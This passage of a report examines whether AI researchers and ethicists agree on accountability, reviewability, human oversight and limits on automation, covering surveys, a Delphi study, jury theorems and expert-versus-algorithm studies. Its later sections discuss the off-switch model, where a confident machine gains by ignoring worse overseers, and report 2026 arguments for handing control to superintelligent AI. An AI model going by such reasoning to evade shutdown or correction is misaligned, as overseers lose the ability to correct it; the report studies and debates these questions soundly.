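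Other surveys are even less specific. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 Pew Research Center study that compared 1,013 AI experts with the US public. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Someone who wants more regulation might be thinking of any of the four principles, or of privacy or copyright.

Pollsters have asked the public more specific questions. According to NatCen, a British social research organisation, 65 per cent of UK adults would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61 per cent if they could get information on how it made them. These questions are close to asking about oversight and reviewability. Putting them to researchers and ethicists would be a fairly cheap way to test whether the two groups agree.

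### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They questioned the experts three times between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion in anonymous rounds.

In the first round, the experts rated a set of AI risks and could give reasons. In the second, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and read the reasons with the names removed. They could then change their answers. The third round repeated this with the new results. Anonymity lets people respond to an argument without knowing whether a famous professor or a junior analyst made it, and repeated rounds give people who misread a definition a chance to correct themselves. Some experts may drift towards the majority, which no version of the method can entirely prevent. Of the 272 experts,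 214 completed all three rounds.

In one part of the study, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor should be for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues set a demanding rule for a panel of this kind, counting a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. If the median was 4, for example, at least nine in ten experts had to answer 3, 4 or 5, and over six in ten had to answer 4.

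Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the 24 risks, and the experts reached consensus on these ratings for most risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treats as one group, also received 4 or 5 on most risks. Users and members of the public mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. In their comments, experts argued that developers make the design choices that affect everyone downstream, and that the public lacks the power to fix the problems. Several thought governments had to act because companies' incentives discourage them from addressing the risks.

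This is strong evidence that people who work on AI risk want developers and governments to take the lead, but it is less direct evidence about accountability. The experts gave a single rating that combined how far an actor ought to act, how able it is to act, and how far it causes the harm. None of these is the same as accountability, because a government could have primary responsibility for preventing cyberattacks in this sense and still answer to nobody when it fails.

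The experts agreed less about actors in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in values, such as how far back along a supply chain responsibility should reach, and think more data wouldn't settle it. In the waterworks case, most people will accept that the developer of a faulty model has some responsibility, but they may disagree about the firm that adapted the model for water treatment, the company that rented out the computers, and the utility itself.

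The study also provides no direct support for human oversight or keeping records, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards organisations should adopt or which would work. They acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. About 20 per cent of the 826 people whom the team approached directly or through colleagues took part, and others came forward through a public form or professional networks. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America.

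### Why overreliance ranked both eighth and twentieth

One of the 24 risks, "overreliance and unsafe use", is close to the concern behind the fourth principle. It ranked eighth when the experts chose their top concerns but only twentieth by severity. The two rankings come from different questions and partly from different people.

For the first ranking, all the experts saw the whole list and chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. For severity, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so at most 111 of the 272 experts rated overreliance. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

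Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap. A risk may seem more prominent to people who don't specialise in it, or the experts may have worried about things that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second seems quite plausible here. If operators at hundreds of waterworks slowly forget how to dose chemicals by hand, there is little to record on a scale of deaths and dollars until the automated system fails. Experts can also consistently worry about a harm because it is likely and widespread while doubting that it will kill a million people.

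The gap may be smaller than it looks. Mean severity for the five highest risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so risks a few places apart in the ranking can differ very little in severity. Although overreliance ranked twentieth, the experts on average gave it, like each of the other 23 risks, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

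Neither ranking is specifically about plant operators, though. The definition covers emotional attachment to chatbots and inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency, so an expert who chose this category as a top concern could have been thinking of teenagers' attachment to chatbots.

### Which risks come first

Researchers disagree most visibly about priorities. In the 2024 survey, 3.4 per cent of the free answers mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other irreversible disaster caused by advanced AI. Another 4.0 per cent concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. O'Donovan and colleagues treat these figures as a corrective to the attention long-term dangers receive in public debate. The Delphi experts, by contrast, put dangerous AI capabilities among the most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe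 from such capabilities within five years if nobody takes further precautions.

Part of this contrast comes from the questions. Asking "What worries you most?" prompts people to weigh how likely something is and how close it feels, while a severity scale directs attention to the worst outcomes. The groups also differ, since most authors of AI papers don't specialise in risk. Their most frequent concerns were similar, though neither was close to a majority choice. Malicious use made up 10.6 per cent of the authors' free answers, and 26.8 per cent of the Delphi experts, who could each choose three risks, picked weapons and cyberattacks.

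The authors are divided partly because they expect different things from the technology. Just over half agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most tasks, is inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. Sceptics were more likely to worry about hype, at 10 per cent compared with 2 per cent of those who thought it inevitable. These answers date from mid-2024, and rapid progress since then may have changed some minds.

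Many individual researchers also have mixed views. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise, Bao and colleagues classed 41 per cent as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits, and about 21 per cent as positive.

These differences affect what people want from the four principles. A researcher who mainly fears criminals will want developers to control who can use a powerful model, which an operator who approves chlorine doses can't do. One who fears that an AI system might resist correction will want a stop control that the system can't disable. Someone worried about uncritical use will most urgently want an operator with the training and time to notice a dirty sensor. All of these people could truthfully tell a pollster that they support human oversight.

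### Grading the agreement

Agreement is strongest on accountability. Most guidelines include it under various names, two-thirds of the surveyed authors would hold the creators of AI systems responsible, and the Delphi experts largely agreed on who should take the lead. Most AI researchers seem to think someone identifiable should bear responsibility for what these systems do. There is much less agreement on how to divide responsibility between developer and deployer, and the surveys don't establish whom either should answer to.

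The evidence supports only moderate agreement on reviewability. Transparency is the most common principle in two of the three guideline reviews, but an organisation can be very open without keeping the records an investigator needs, as the waterworks example showed. Nobody in these studies counted reviewability separately or asked researchers about it. Many people who disagree about explanations could probably accept reviewability, since keeping good records places few limits on how a system works, but this is a guess about their reasoning.

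Human oversight also deserves a moderate grade, though a less secure one than its prominence in policy would suggest. The best figure is the 69 per cent from a review of 36 documents. Few researchers would probably object to the bare statement that people should be able to stop an AI system used for important decisions. It is unknown how many would require a person to approve each output, and most of the practical disagreement is about that requirement.

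These grades apply to researchers much better than to ethicists. Zhang's team sampled machine learning authors. The 2024 survey reached some social scientists who study AI, and the Delphi panel included specialists in AI ethics, but neither team reports ethicists separately in its main results. Guidelines are a poor substitute because a drafting group may include very few ethicists, as the European Commission's did. Philosophers who write about oversight and accountability generally treat them as worth having and argue about what they require, as Baum and Laux do when they deny that approving every output is oversight. But philosophers who write about oversight may not be typical of ethicists. It is plausible that most ethicists support the principles, but these studies can't confirm it.

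There isn't enough evidence to grade agreement on limiting automation in critical infrastructure. None of the three guideline reviews has a category for it, and Jobin and colleagues cite only one document that mentions harm to infrastructure. The machine learning authors of 2019 wanted companies and governments to prevent failures of critical AI systems, but one could try to do that with better software, without limiting reliance on it. The Delphi experts rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk, but utilities shared a category with transport, warehouses and shops. An expert who thought water companies were badly exposed and shops were fairly safe had to give them the same score.

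## Does agreement show that the principles are right?

Even if a good survey found that nearly every AI researcher and ethicist endorses the four principles, the experts might mean different things by the same words. They could also all be mistaken, particularly if they got their opinions from one another.

### Same words, different demands

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreement. Philosophers call such ideas essentially contested, meaning that people who understand them perfectly well can still dispute what they require because their moral and political beliefs differ. "Effective oversight" seems to be contested in much the same way.

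Medicine also relies on broad principles (respect autonomy, do good, avoid harm, be just), but Mittelstadt names four things that make them workable there and are missing from AI development. The first is a common aim, the patient's health, backed by a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a company's developers owe their main duty to shareholders. The second is a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new rules. The third is a set of proven ways to put principles into practice, including ethics committees and precedents. The fourth is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but a programmer expelled from a professional association can generally keep programming.

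Mittelstadt also denies that consensus on a principle justifies the rules people draw from it. The principle that people should oversee important decisions does not imply that an operator must approve every chlorine dose. That rule needs a separate argument about how fast a bad dose reaches the taps and what the operator can check.

This last point is hard to answer, but the comparison with medicine counts less against the principles than it did when Mittelstadt made it, because the EU AI Act has since attached fines to duties on oversight and logging. His argument also fits developers better than the organisations that use their systems. A water utility, for example, has a common aim in safe water, long-standing quality standards and a regulator. Defenders of principles add that even vague ones can change a profession's culture, as when medicine moved away from "doctor knows best". A doctor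 who has absorbed respect for autonomy will check that a patient understands the operation, where another might just collect a signature.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, think principles are a useful start but guide action only once people face the conflicts between them. They cite a House of Lords committee, which said nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but may be unable to explain their decisions fully. Taken literally, the committee's rule would keep those systems out of hospitals, which could cost lives.

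The four principles can also conflict with each other. An operator who must write down a reason for every dose has less time to check the next one, so reviewability interferes with oversight. Accountability can do the same, because operators will learn not to override the system if the utility punishes every override that turns out badly. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs from conflicts that arise only from current technology or social arrangements. The two conflicts above look like the second, fixable kind, since software can log the readings and managers can promise not to punish honest mistakes.

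Someone can accept all this and still want the list of principles. Some guidelines already direct developers to choose between competing goals, record the choice and explain it to users. They may also indicate which goal usually matters more, for instance by giving explanation more weight in policing than in healthcare. A principle also helps people see what a compromise gives up. But more precise principles tend to have fewer supporters. Whittlestone and colleagues cite industry pledges not to develop autonomous weapons, which are specific enough to hold people to but have many dissenters.

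Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is much harsher. He calls the principles meaningless, because a company can define "justice" to suit a product it has already designed. He calls them isolated, because engineers train and work in places that otherwise mostly ignore ethics, and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. He cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference compared with a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All of them said ethics was important, but none said their development practices took it into account.

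These studies are good evidence that publishing a code doesn't change behaviour by itself, but weaker evidence about principles that inspectors enforce. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Voluntary principles can also lead to enforceable ones, as when the drafters of the AI Act drew on the European Commission's expert group.

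Munn also argues that guidelines are a dangerous distraction because they take money and expertise from better work. He does not estimate how much they take or where it would otherwise have gone. The better work includes audits, documentation of datasets, clear lines of accountability, and lawsuits or bans for offenders. These measures are close to reviewability and accountability with enforcement added, so Munn seems to object more to how organisations use principles than to these particular principles.

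### Agreeing for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), thought a free society could manage with a good deal of disagreement beneath its shared principles, though such disagreement has looked like a defect so far in this report. Citizens of a democracy will never all share a religion or a philosophy, but they may support the same principles of justice for different reasons. In his example, one citizen accepts basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, and another because he follows Kant or Mill. A third has no wider theory and thinks that these political values normally outweigh whatever opposes them.

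Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other on becoming dominant. Rawls's test is whether people would keep supporting a principle if their own side gained power. He was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, but one could apply a similar test to an AI company that endorses human oversight. Its endorsement would be a truce if the company would withdraw it once regulators and customers stopped asking for oversight.

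He also says that agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to assess whether institutions satisfy them. Many AI guidelines would do badly by this standard. Two groups that both want effective oversight have agreed on little if they have no shared way to tell whether an operator is really checking the doses.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) focuses on people who disagree about principles but agree about cases. When the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to write sentencing guidelines, they disagreed about which crimes deserved the worst punishment and lacked the evidence to base detailed sentences on deterrence. They therefore gave up on a general theory and started mainly from the average of past sentences. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Such agreements let people make the decisions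 they have to make, and those who lose a case aren't told that their deepest convictions are wrong.

Sunstein applies the same term to agreement on an abstraction that people then apply differently. Legislators may all vote for "a margin of safety", for example, and leave an agency to work out what it means. Most AI principles are like this. He mainly defends agreement on particular results and the modest rules behind them, so his argument supports a rule about chlorine pumps better than a declaration in favour of oversight. He also warns that agreement does not guarantee a good outcome. The Sentencing Commission, for example, may have carried old prejudices into its averages.

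Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, written while Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group. They were concerned about a split between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. Where such a dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, they suggest that both groups back the same policy for their own reasons. For example, people who worry about operators losing their skills and people who worry about AI that resists control could both support a rule that any operator must be able to switch to manual dosing within a minute, and that the utility must test the switch every month.

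Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has limits. It may break down when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, it may settle on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which suppresses debate without achieving anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements tied to concrete measures, such as certification with named safety tests.

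### Three supporters and a hard case

A Kantian, a consequentialist and a democratic theorist could all support human oversight of a system that decides claims for disability benefit. The Kantian thinks an official owes each claimant a hearing as a person with reasons of her own. The consequentialist thinks oversight is worthwhile because officials catch harmful mistakes. The democratic theorist wants public power to stay with people whom citizens can question and remove.

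Years of careful trials might show that the system makes fewer serious mistakes when officials can't override it, because their overrides cause more mistakes than they correct. The consequentialist would then drop the override and keep checking the overall results. Many Kantians would keep it, accepting some extra errors so that people get a proper hearing. The democratic theorist might accept full automation, but only if an elected legislature had approved it and could reverse it.

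Canca (2020) distinguishes core principles from instrumental ones, which helps explain the split. Core principles, such as respect for autonomy, protect things that are valuable for their own sake, while instrumental principles, such as transparency, matter because they serve the core ones. Oversight is mainly instrumental, and the three supporters want it to serve different ends. They may not disagree about every system. If the same trial results came from the waterworks, the Kantian might well give up the override, since a pump controller isn't used to judge people.

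Even when the three disagree, they can understand exactly why. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes this as "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of how different considerations lead to different preferences. They could agree, for example, that better data on errors would sway the consequentialist but have little effect on the Kantian. An agency would then at least know which disputes more research could settle.

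### Nine judges

Agreement can also be evidence that a claim is true. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for this in 1785. In his simplest case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, a group chooses between two answers, such as guilty and not guilty, by majority vote. If each member is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

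If nine judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right, which are about 25, 25, 16, 6 and 1 per cent. If eight of the judges copy the ninth, there is only one independent opinion, and the majority is right 60 per cent of the time.

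The difference is much larger when all nine agree. The last column of the table assumes that both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes.

| How the judges decide | Majority is right | They are right, given that all nine agree |
|---|---|---|
| All nine independently | 73% | 97% |
| Three groups of three, each copying its own leader | 65% | 77% |
| Eight copy the ninth | 60% | 60% |

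AI guidelines look close to unanimous on accountability, since hardly any organisation publishes a case against it. How strongly this agreement supports the principles depends almost entirely on how the organisations reached it. In 2019, Whittlestone and colleagues wondered whether the convergence was "merely a shallow consensus" among groups that had read similar papers. Brazil's principles, for example, nearly copy the OECD's headings, so counting the two as separate endorsements comes close to counting one endorsement twice.

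Even partial dependence between errors can make unanimous mistakes much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels with 14 members, each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not identify those cases.

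Borrowing doesn't make agreement worthless, though. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that a common influence doesn't by itself rule out independence. A committee adds its own judgment if it reads the OECD's text, looks for problems and would have changed the text had it found any, but not if it pastes the text in to meet a deadline. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a more basic tension between independence and competence. This could affect AI, because people become well informed partly by reading the same work, and then they share its mistakes.

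Better evidence may come from people who faced different problems and reached similar answers. The French lawmakers of 1978 and the later campaigners against autonomous weapons both wanted people to keep control of serious decisions. They probably weren't fully independent either, but their agreement seems to be stronger evidence than agreement between two AI guidelines published in the same spring.

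Condorcet's argument also assumes that voters report what they believe. Mittelstadt points out that a developer loses nothing by signing a voluntary code and can improve its reputation. A developer might therefore sign whether or not it thought the principles were right.

### Who is an expert on this?

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the nine independent judges were right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be right just 27 per cent of the time. So it matters whether AI researchers are reliable on moral questions.

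The case for human oversight depends on both factual and moral questions. On the factual side, people who build dosing models know more than most about whether one fails when a sensor gets dirty, but psychologists and plant engineers are better placed to say whether a tired operator would notice the failure. How bad it is to refuse someone a benefit without a hearing is a moral question, and training in machine learning gives nobody special authority on it. A claimant may see things about it that a researcher has never had to consider.

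Ethicists have a better claim, though a limited one. They know the arguments, and they practise spotting inconsistencies and hidden assumptions. But they disagree about fundamentals, and there is no agreed way to check their record as one might check a weather forecaster's. It also isn't clear who belongs to the profession. Frank and Klincewicz (2024), in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, treat who counts as an AI ethicist and what qualifications they need as open questions. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, calls the field a "growing cottage industry" and says there is no ethics of printing or hammers. The comparison with printing isn't quite fair, since journalists and publishers do have codes about what they print.

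It seems reasonable to defer to AI researchers about how systems fail, and to take ethicists' arguments seriously without treating their votes as decisive. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a similar debate about whether affected people or experts in ethics should decide which values an AI system follows. Condorcet's theorem offers limited help in that debate, because people may not be competent or independent judges, or even share a standard of correctness.

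### If there is a right answer

In a book chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann write that the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that an objectively correct answer exists. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers.

Moral realists think that whether a principle is right doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For them, consensus on human oversight is evidence that the principle is right, but it counts for less if people copied one another or share a bias, and it could still be mistaken. In an example from Rawls, sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants disagreed about much else but agreed that rulers should suppress heresy, a view few people would now defend.

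Constructivists think that moral principles are right because of how people would arrive at them, for instance because informed people would accept them on fair terms. On this view, the right sort of agreement helps make a principle right, as well as being evidence that it is. But this is usually agreement that people *would* reach under fair conditions, and a list of principles that companies and officials have actually signed may fall well short of that standard.

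Realists and constructivists have different reasons to care about who wrote the guidelines. People in Africa and South America, benefit claimants and plant operators have had little say in most declarations. A realist would worry about losing evidence, because these people might have noticed errors that the drafters all shared. For a constructivist, leaving out people who must live with the decisions can mean that the agreement doesn't justify the principles at all, even if every expert has signed it.

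## Why keep people in charge when a machine may decide better?

If agreement alone can't justify human oversight, its supporters need reasons. The most familiar reason is that people make better decisions than machines, at least in difficult cases. Researchers were testing versions of that claim before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, and human experts have mostly done badly in these tests.

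### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those from a formula a clerk could apply. The predictions covered outcomes such as whether a student would pass, a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues later reviewed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did clearly better than experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clearly worse in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were roughly tied.

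Consistency probably explains much of this. A parole officer may judge the same file differently on Monday and on Friday, but a formula gives the same result both times. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued in 1979 that experts are good at picking the facts that matter and bad at combining them. Even formulas that gave every fact equal weight often beat the experts.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's. Judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court. The team trained the algorithm on cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. In one simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to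 jail reduced what the team called crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man who mutters that he is leaving town. The data include his age and charges but not the muttering, so the algorithm may count him as safe because released men with similar files came back to court. Kleinberg's team could partly solve this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The team started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their behaviour was known, and had the algorithm choose some of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate.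 The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges. But the team could not use this check to learn what would happen if the algorithm released people whom every judge would jail.

The technology in that study is now out of date. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into an exercise. The doctor or AI system began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80 per cent of cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent. The system also spent less on tests. The doctors were generalists who, unlike in normal practice, had to work without colleagues or internet searches. The exercise also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Still, the gap is large, and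 companies have since released much stronger models.

None of these results settles what to do with a prediction. An algorithm can estimate that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court, but somebody has to decide whether that risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave a well-known example that favours the experts. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People can notice facts the system was not designed to consider, which is a good reason to let them step in.

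But people see exceptions like the professor's broken leg too often. In Grove's studies, experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, even though one would expect interviews to reveal such exceptions. Modern AI can also take in more of these unusual facts. For example, a language model that reads the professor's email will probably detect the broken leg.

So this reason weakens as AI improves, but it can still hold after the machine becomes more accurate than the person. As with the nine judges, a second opinion is worth having if its mistakes are at least partly independent of the first's. A less accurate person can still help, provided someone has a way to find out which is right when the person and the machine disagree. Experiments can test whether real overseers manage this.

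### Someone who could be in your place

Another argument, which has little to do with accuracy, is that people who pass judgment in a democracy should themselves be liable to face it. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, made this argument in 2019. Unlike a machine, a judge who sends someone to prison knows what it would mean to lose years of her own life, and could in principle stand trial herself. On this view, a defendant is entitled to a judge who could also face judgment, even if a machine would sentence flawlessly.

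The argument is strongest for punishment and gets weaker as the decision becomes less personal. Few people would feel wronged if no person reviewed their spam. The argument also relies on a generous view of human officials. Many judges will never live anything like the defendant's life, and an official with 60 files to clear in a morning may not think about any of the claimants as people.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether a right to a human decision could rest on overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, or harm to others. He concluded that none of these supports a general right. He proposed that courts enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", mainly to address concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

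A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of the defendants to whom it assigns a 20 per cent risk of missing court, about 20 per cent should miss it. People can test this, which they usually can't do with a judge's intuition. But calibration isn't enough. If 15 per cent of all defendants miss court, a system that assigns everyone a 15 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to do so.

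Calibration can also conflict with other ideas of fairness. When two groups miss court at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both groups generally can't also produce each kind of error at the same rate in both. Statisticians proved this in the 2010s, and a better algorithm can't avoid the conflict unless it predicts perfectly. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, so a right to a good machine decision still depends on people first deciding what counts as good.

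Huq's proposal seems right for many routine decisions, particularly where the alternative is a rushed official. But it doesn't quite answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose reason for keeping people in charge doesn't depend on how well the machine decides.

### Power that people can question

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), or rule by algorithm, the legal philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions need more than good results to be legitimate, because the people who live under them should be able to understand them and take part in them. Algorithms may get better results by methods that nobody can follow, so a government that adopts them would gain accuracy but lose legitimacy. Refusing to use them may mean giving up real benefits, and Danaher doubted that having people review the outputs or insisting on simpler algorithms would be enough.

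He built on the philosopher David Estlund's work on rule by experts. Estlund's reply to someone who claims to know best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing the right interest rate doesn't by itself give anyone authority to set it.

But most citizens couldn't explain how central bankers choose the interest rates they live with. They have some protection because a parliament can question the bankers and change their instructions. If that is enough to make the bankers' power legitimate, a parliament could presumably authorise an algorithm on the same terms. So Danaher's concern supports requiring that somebody answer for the system and that citizens be able to withdraw its authority, but it doesn't clearly require a person to make each decision.

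Better AI may ease the problem of understanding, if systems learn to explain themselves truthfully. It won't ease the problem of consent.

### A machine with the wrong aims

The last reason is that people might give a system the wrong aim and notice only after it has started acting. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues modelled this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a machine designed to pursue what people want, but uncertain what that is, can serve that aim better by letting a person switch it off.

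Suppose a system that runs a reservoir estimates that opening a gate has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it opens the gate without asking anyone, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first consults a person who always recognises the harmful case and prevents it, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system therefore has a reason to leave people able to switch it off.

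The benefit of consulting a person depends on how well they judge. If they judge wrongly 30 per cent of the time, whichever case they face, the expected gain from consulting them falls to 3. At 40 per cent it is 2, no better than acting alone, and with a worse overseer the machine does more good by ignoring them. A machine that was certain of the result would also gain nothing by asking. So this argument weakens as a well-meaning machine becomes surer of its judgment and people's judgment falls behind the machine's.

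But the calculation assumes that the machine has good aims, which outsiders can't easily check. A machine with the wrong aims might be just as confident. Until people can reliably tell the two apart, the case for an off switch grows stronger as machines become more capable, because mistaken aims can then do more damage.

In practice, keeping people in charge means keeping particular people in charge, and some of them may have worse aims than the machine. A machine that always accepts correction, for example, will accept it from a dictator.

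### The case for handing over

Some people who work on AI think humanity should eventually stop insisting on control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports their argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer, they argue, people should drive much less, and anyone who insists on driving endangers others for the sake of feeling in control.

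Others would go much further than automating cars. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the right ones. That condition assumes away the possibility of wrong aims, and Teslo asks how people could ever establish that it had been met. She also asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

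A more resigned version is that handover will happen whether or not it is good. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this belief the industry's "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said it is consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo much the same, adding that rule by a benevolent AI would still be better than everyone dying.

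Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but considers the suggested alternatives either worse or too unstable to last. He says the only way he knows to avoid both handover and something at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. This is awkward for the AI company leaders who reject handover, because their companies are still trying to build such systems.

### The quarrel of November 2026

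The argument became public on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published Mills's report. Her unnamed sources described a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

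Mills contrasted these remarks with those of rival executives, who hadn't named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of those tasks was mixed, and he thought society might need to slow or stop some deployments while people adapt to job losses, and limit how independently AI builds the next AI systems.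 *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that he compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient.

The distinction deals with some of Mills's examples better than others. Someone can want machines to take over a life-critical task such as driving and still want people to govern. But in a 2024 essay Amodei had also described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is much closer to governing, though he presented it as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the reply consistent with Amodei's public statements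 over the years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed that support more explicitly.

It is hard to say how many people at Anthropic or elsewhere hold the view. Mills's sources gave no numbers. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support handover, but the figure doesn't come from a survey, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay.

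The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Castro reports that Altman, too, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with him.

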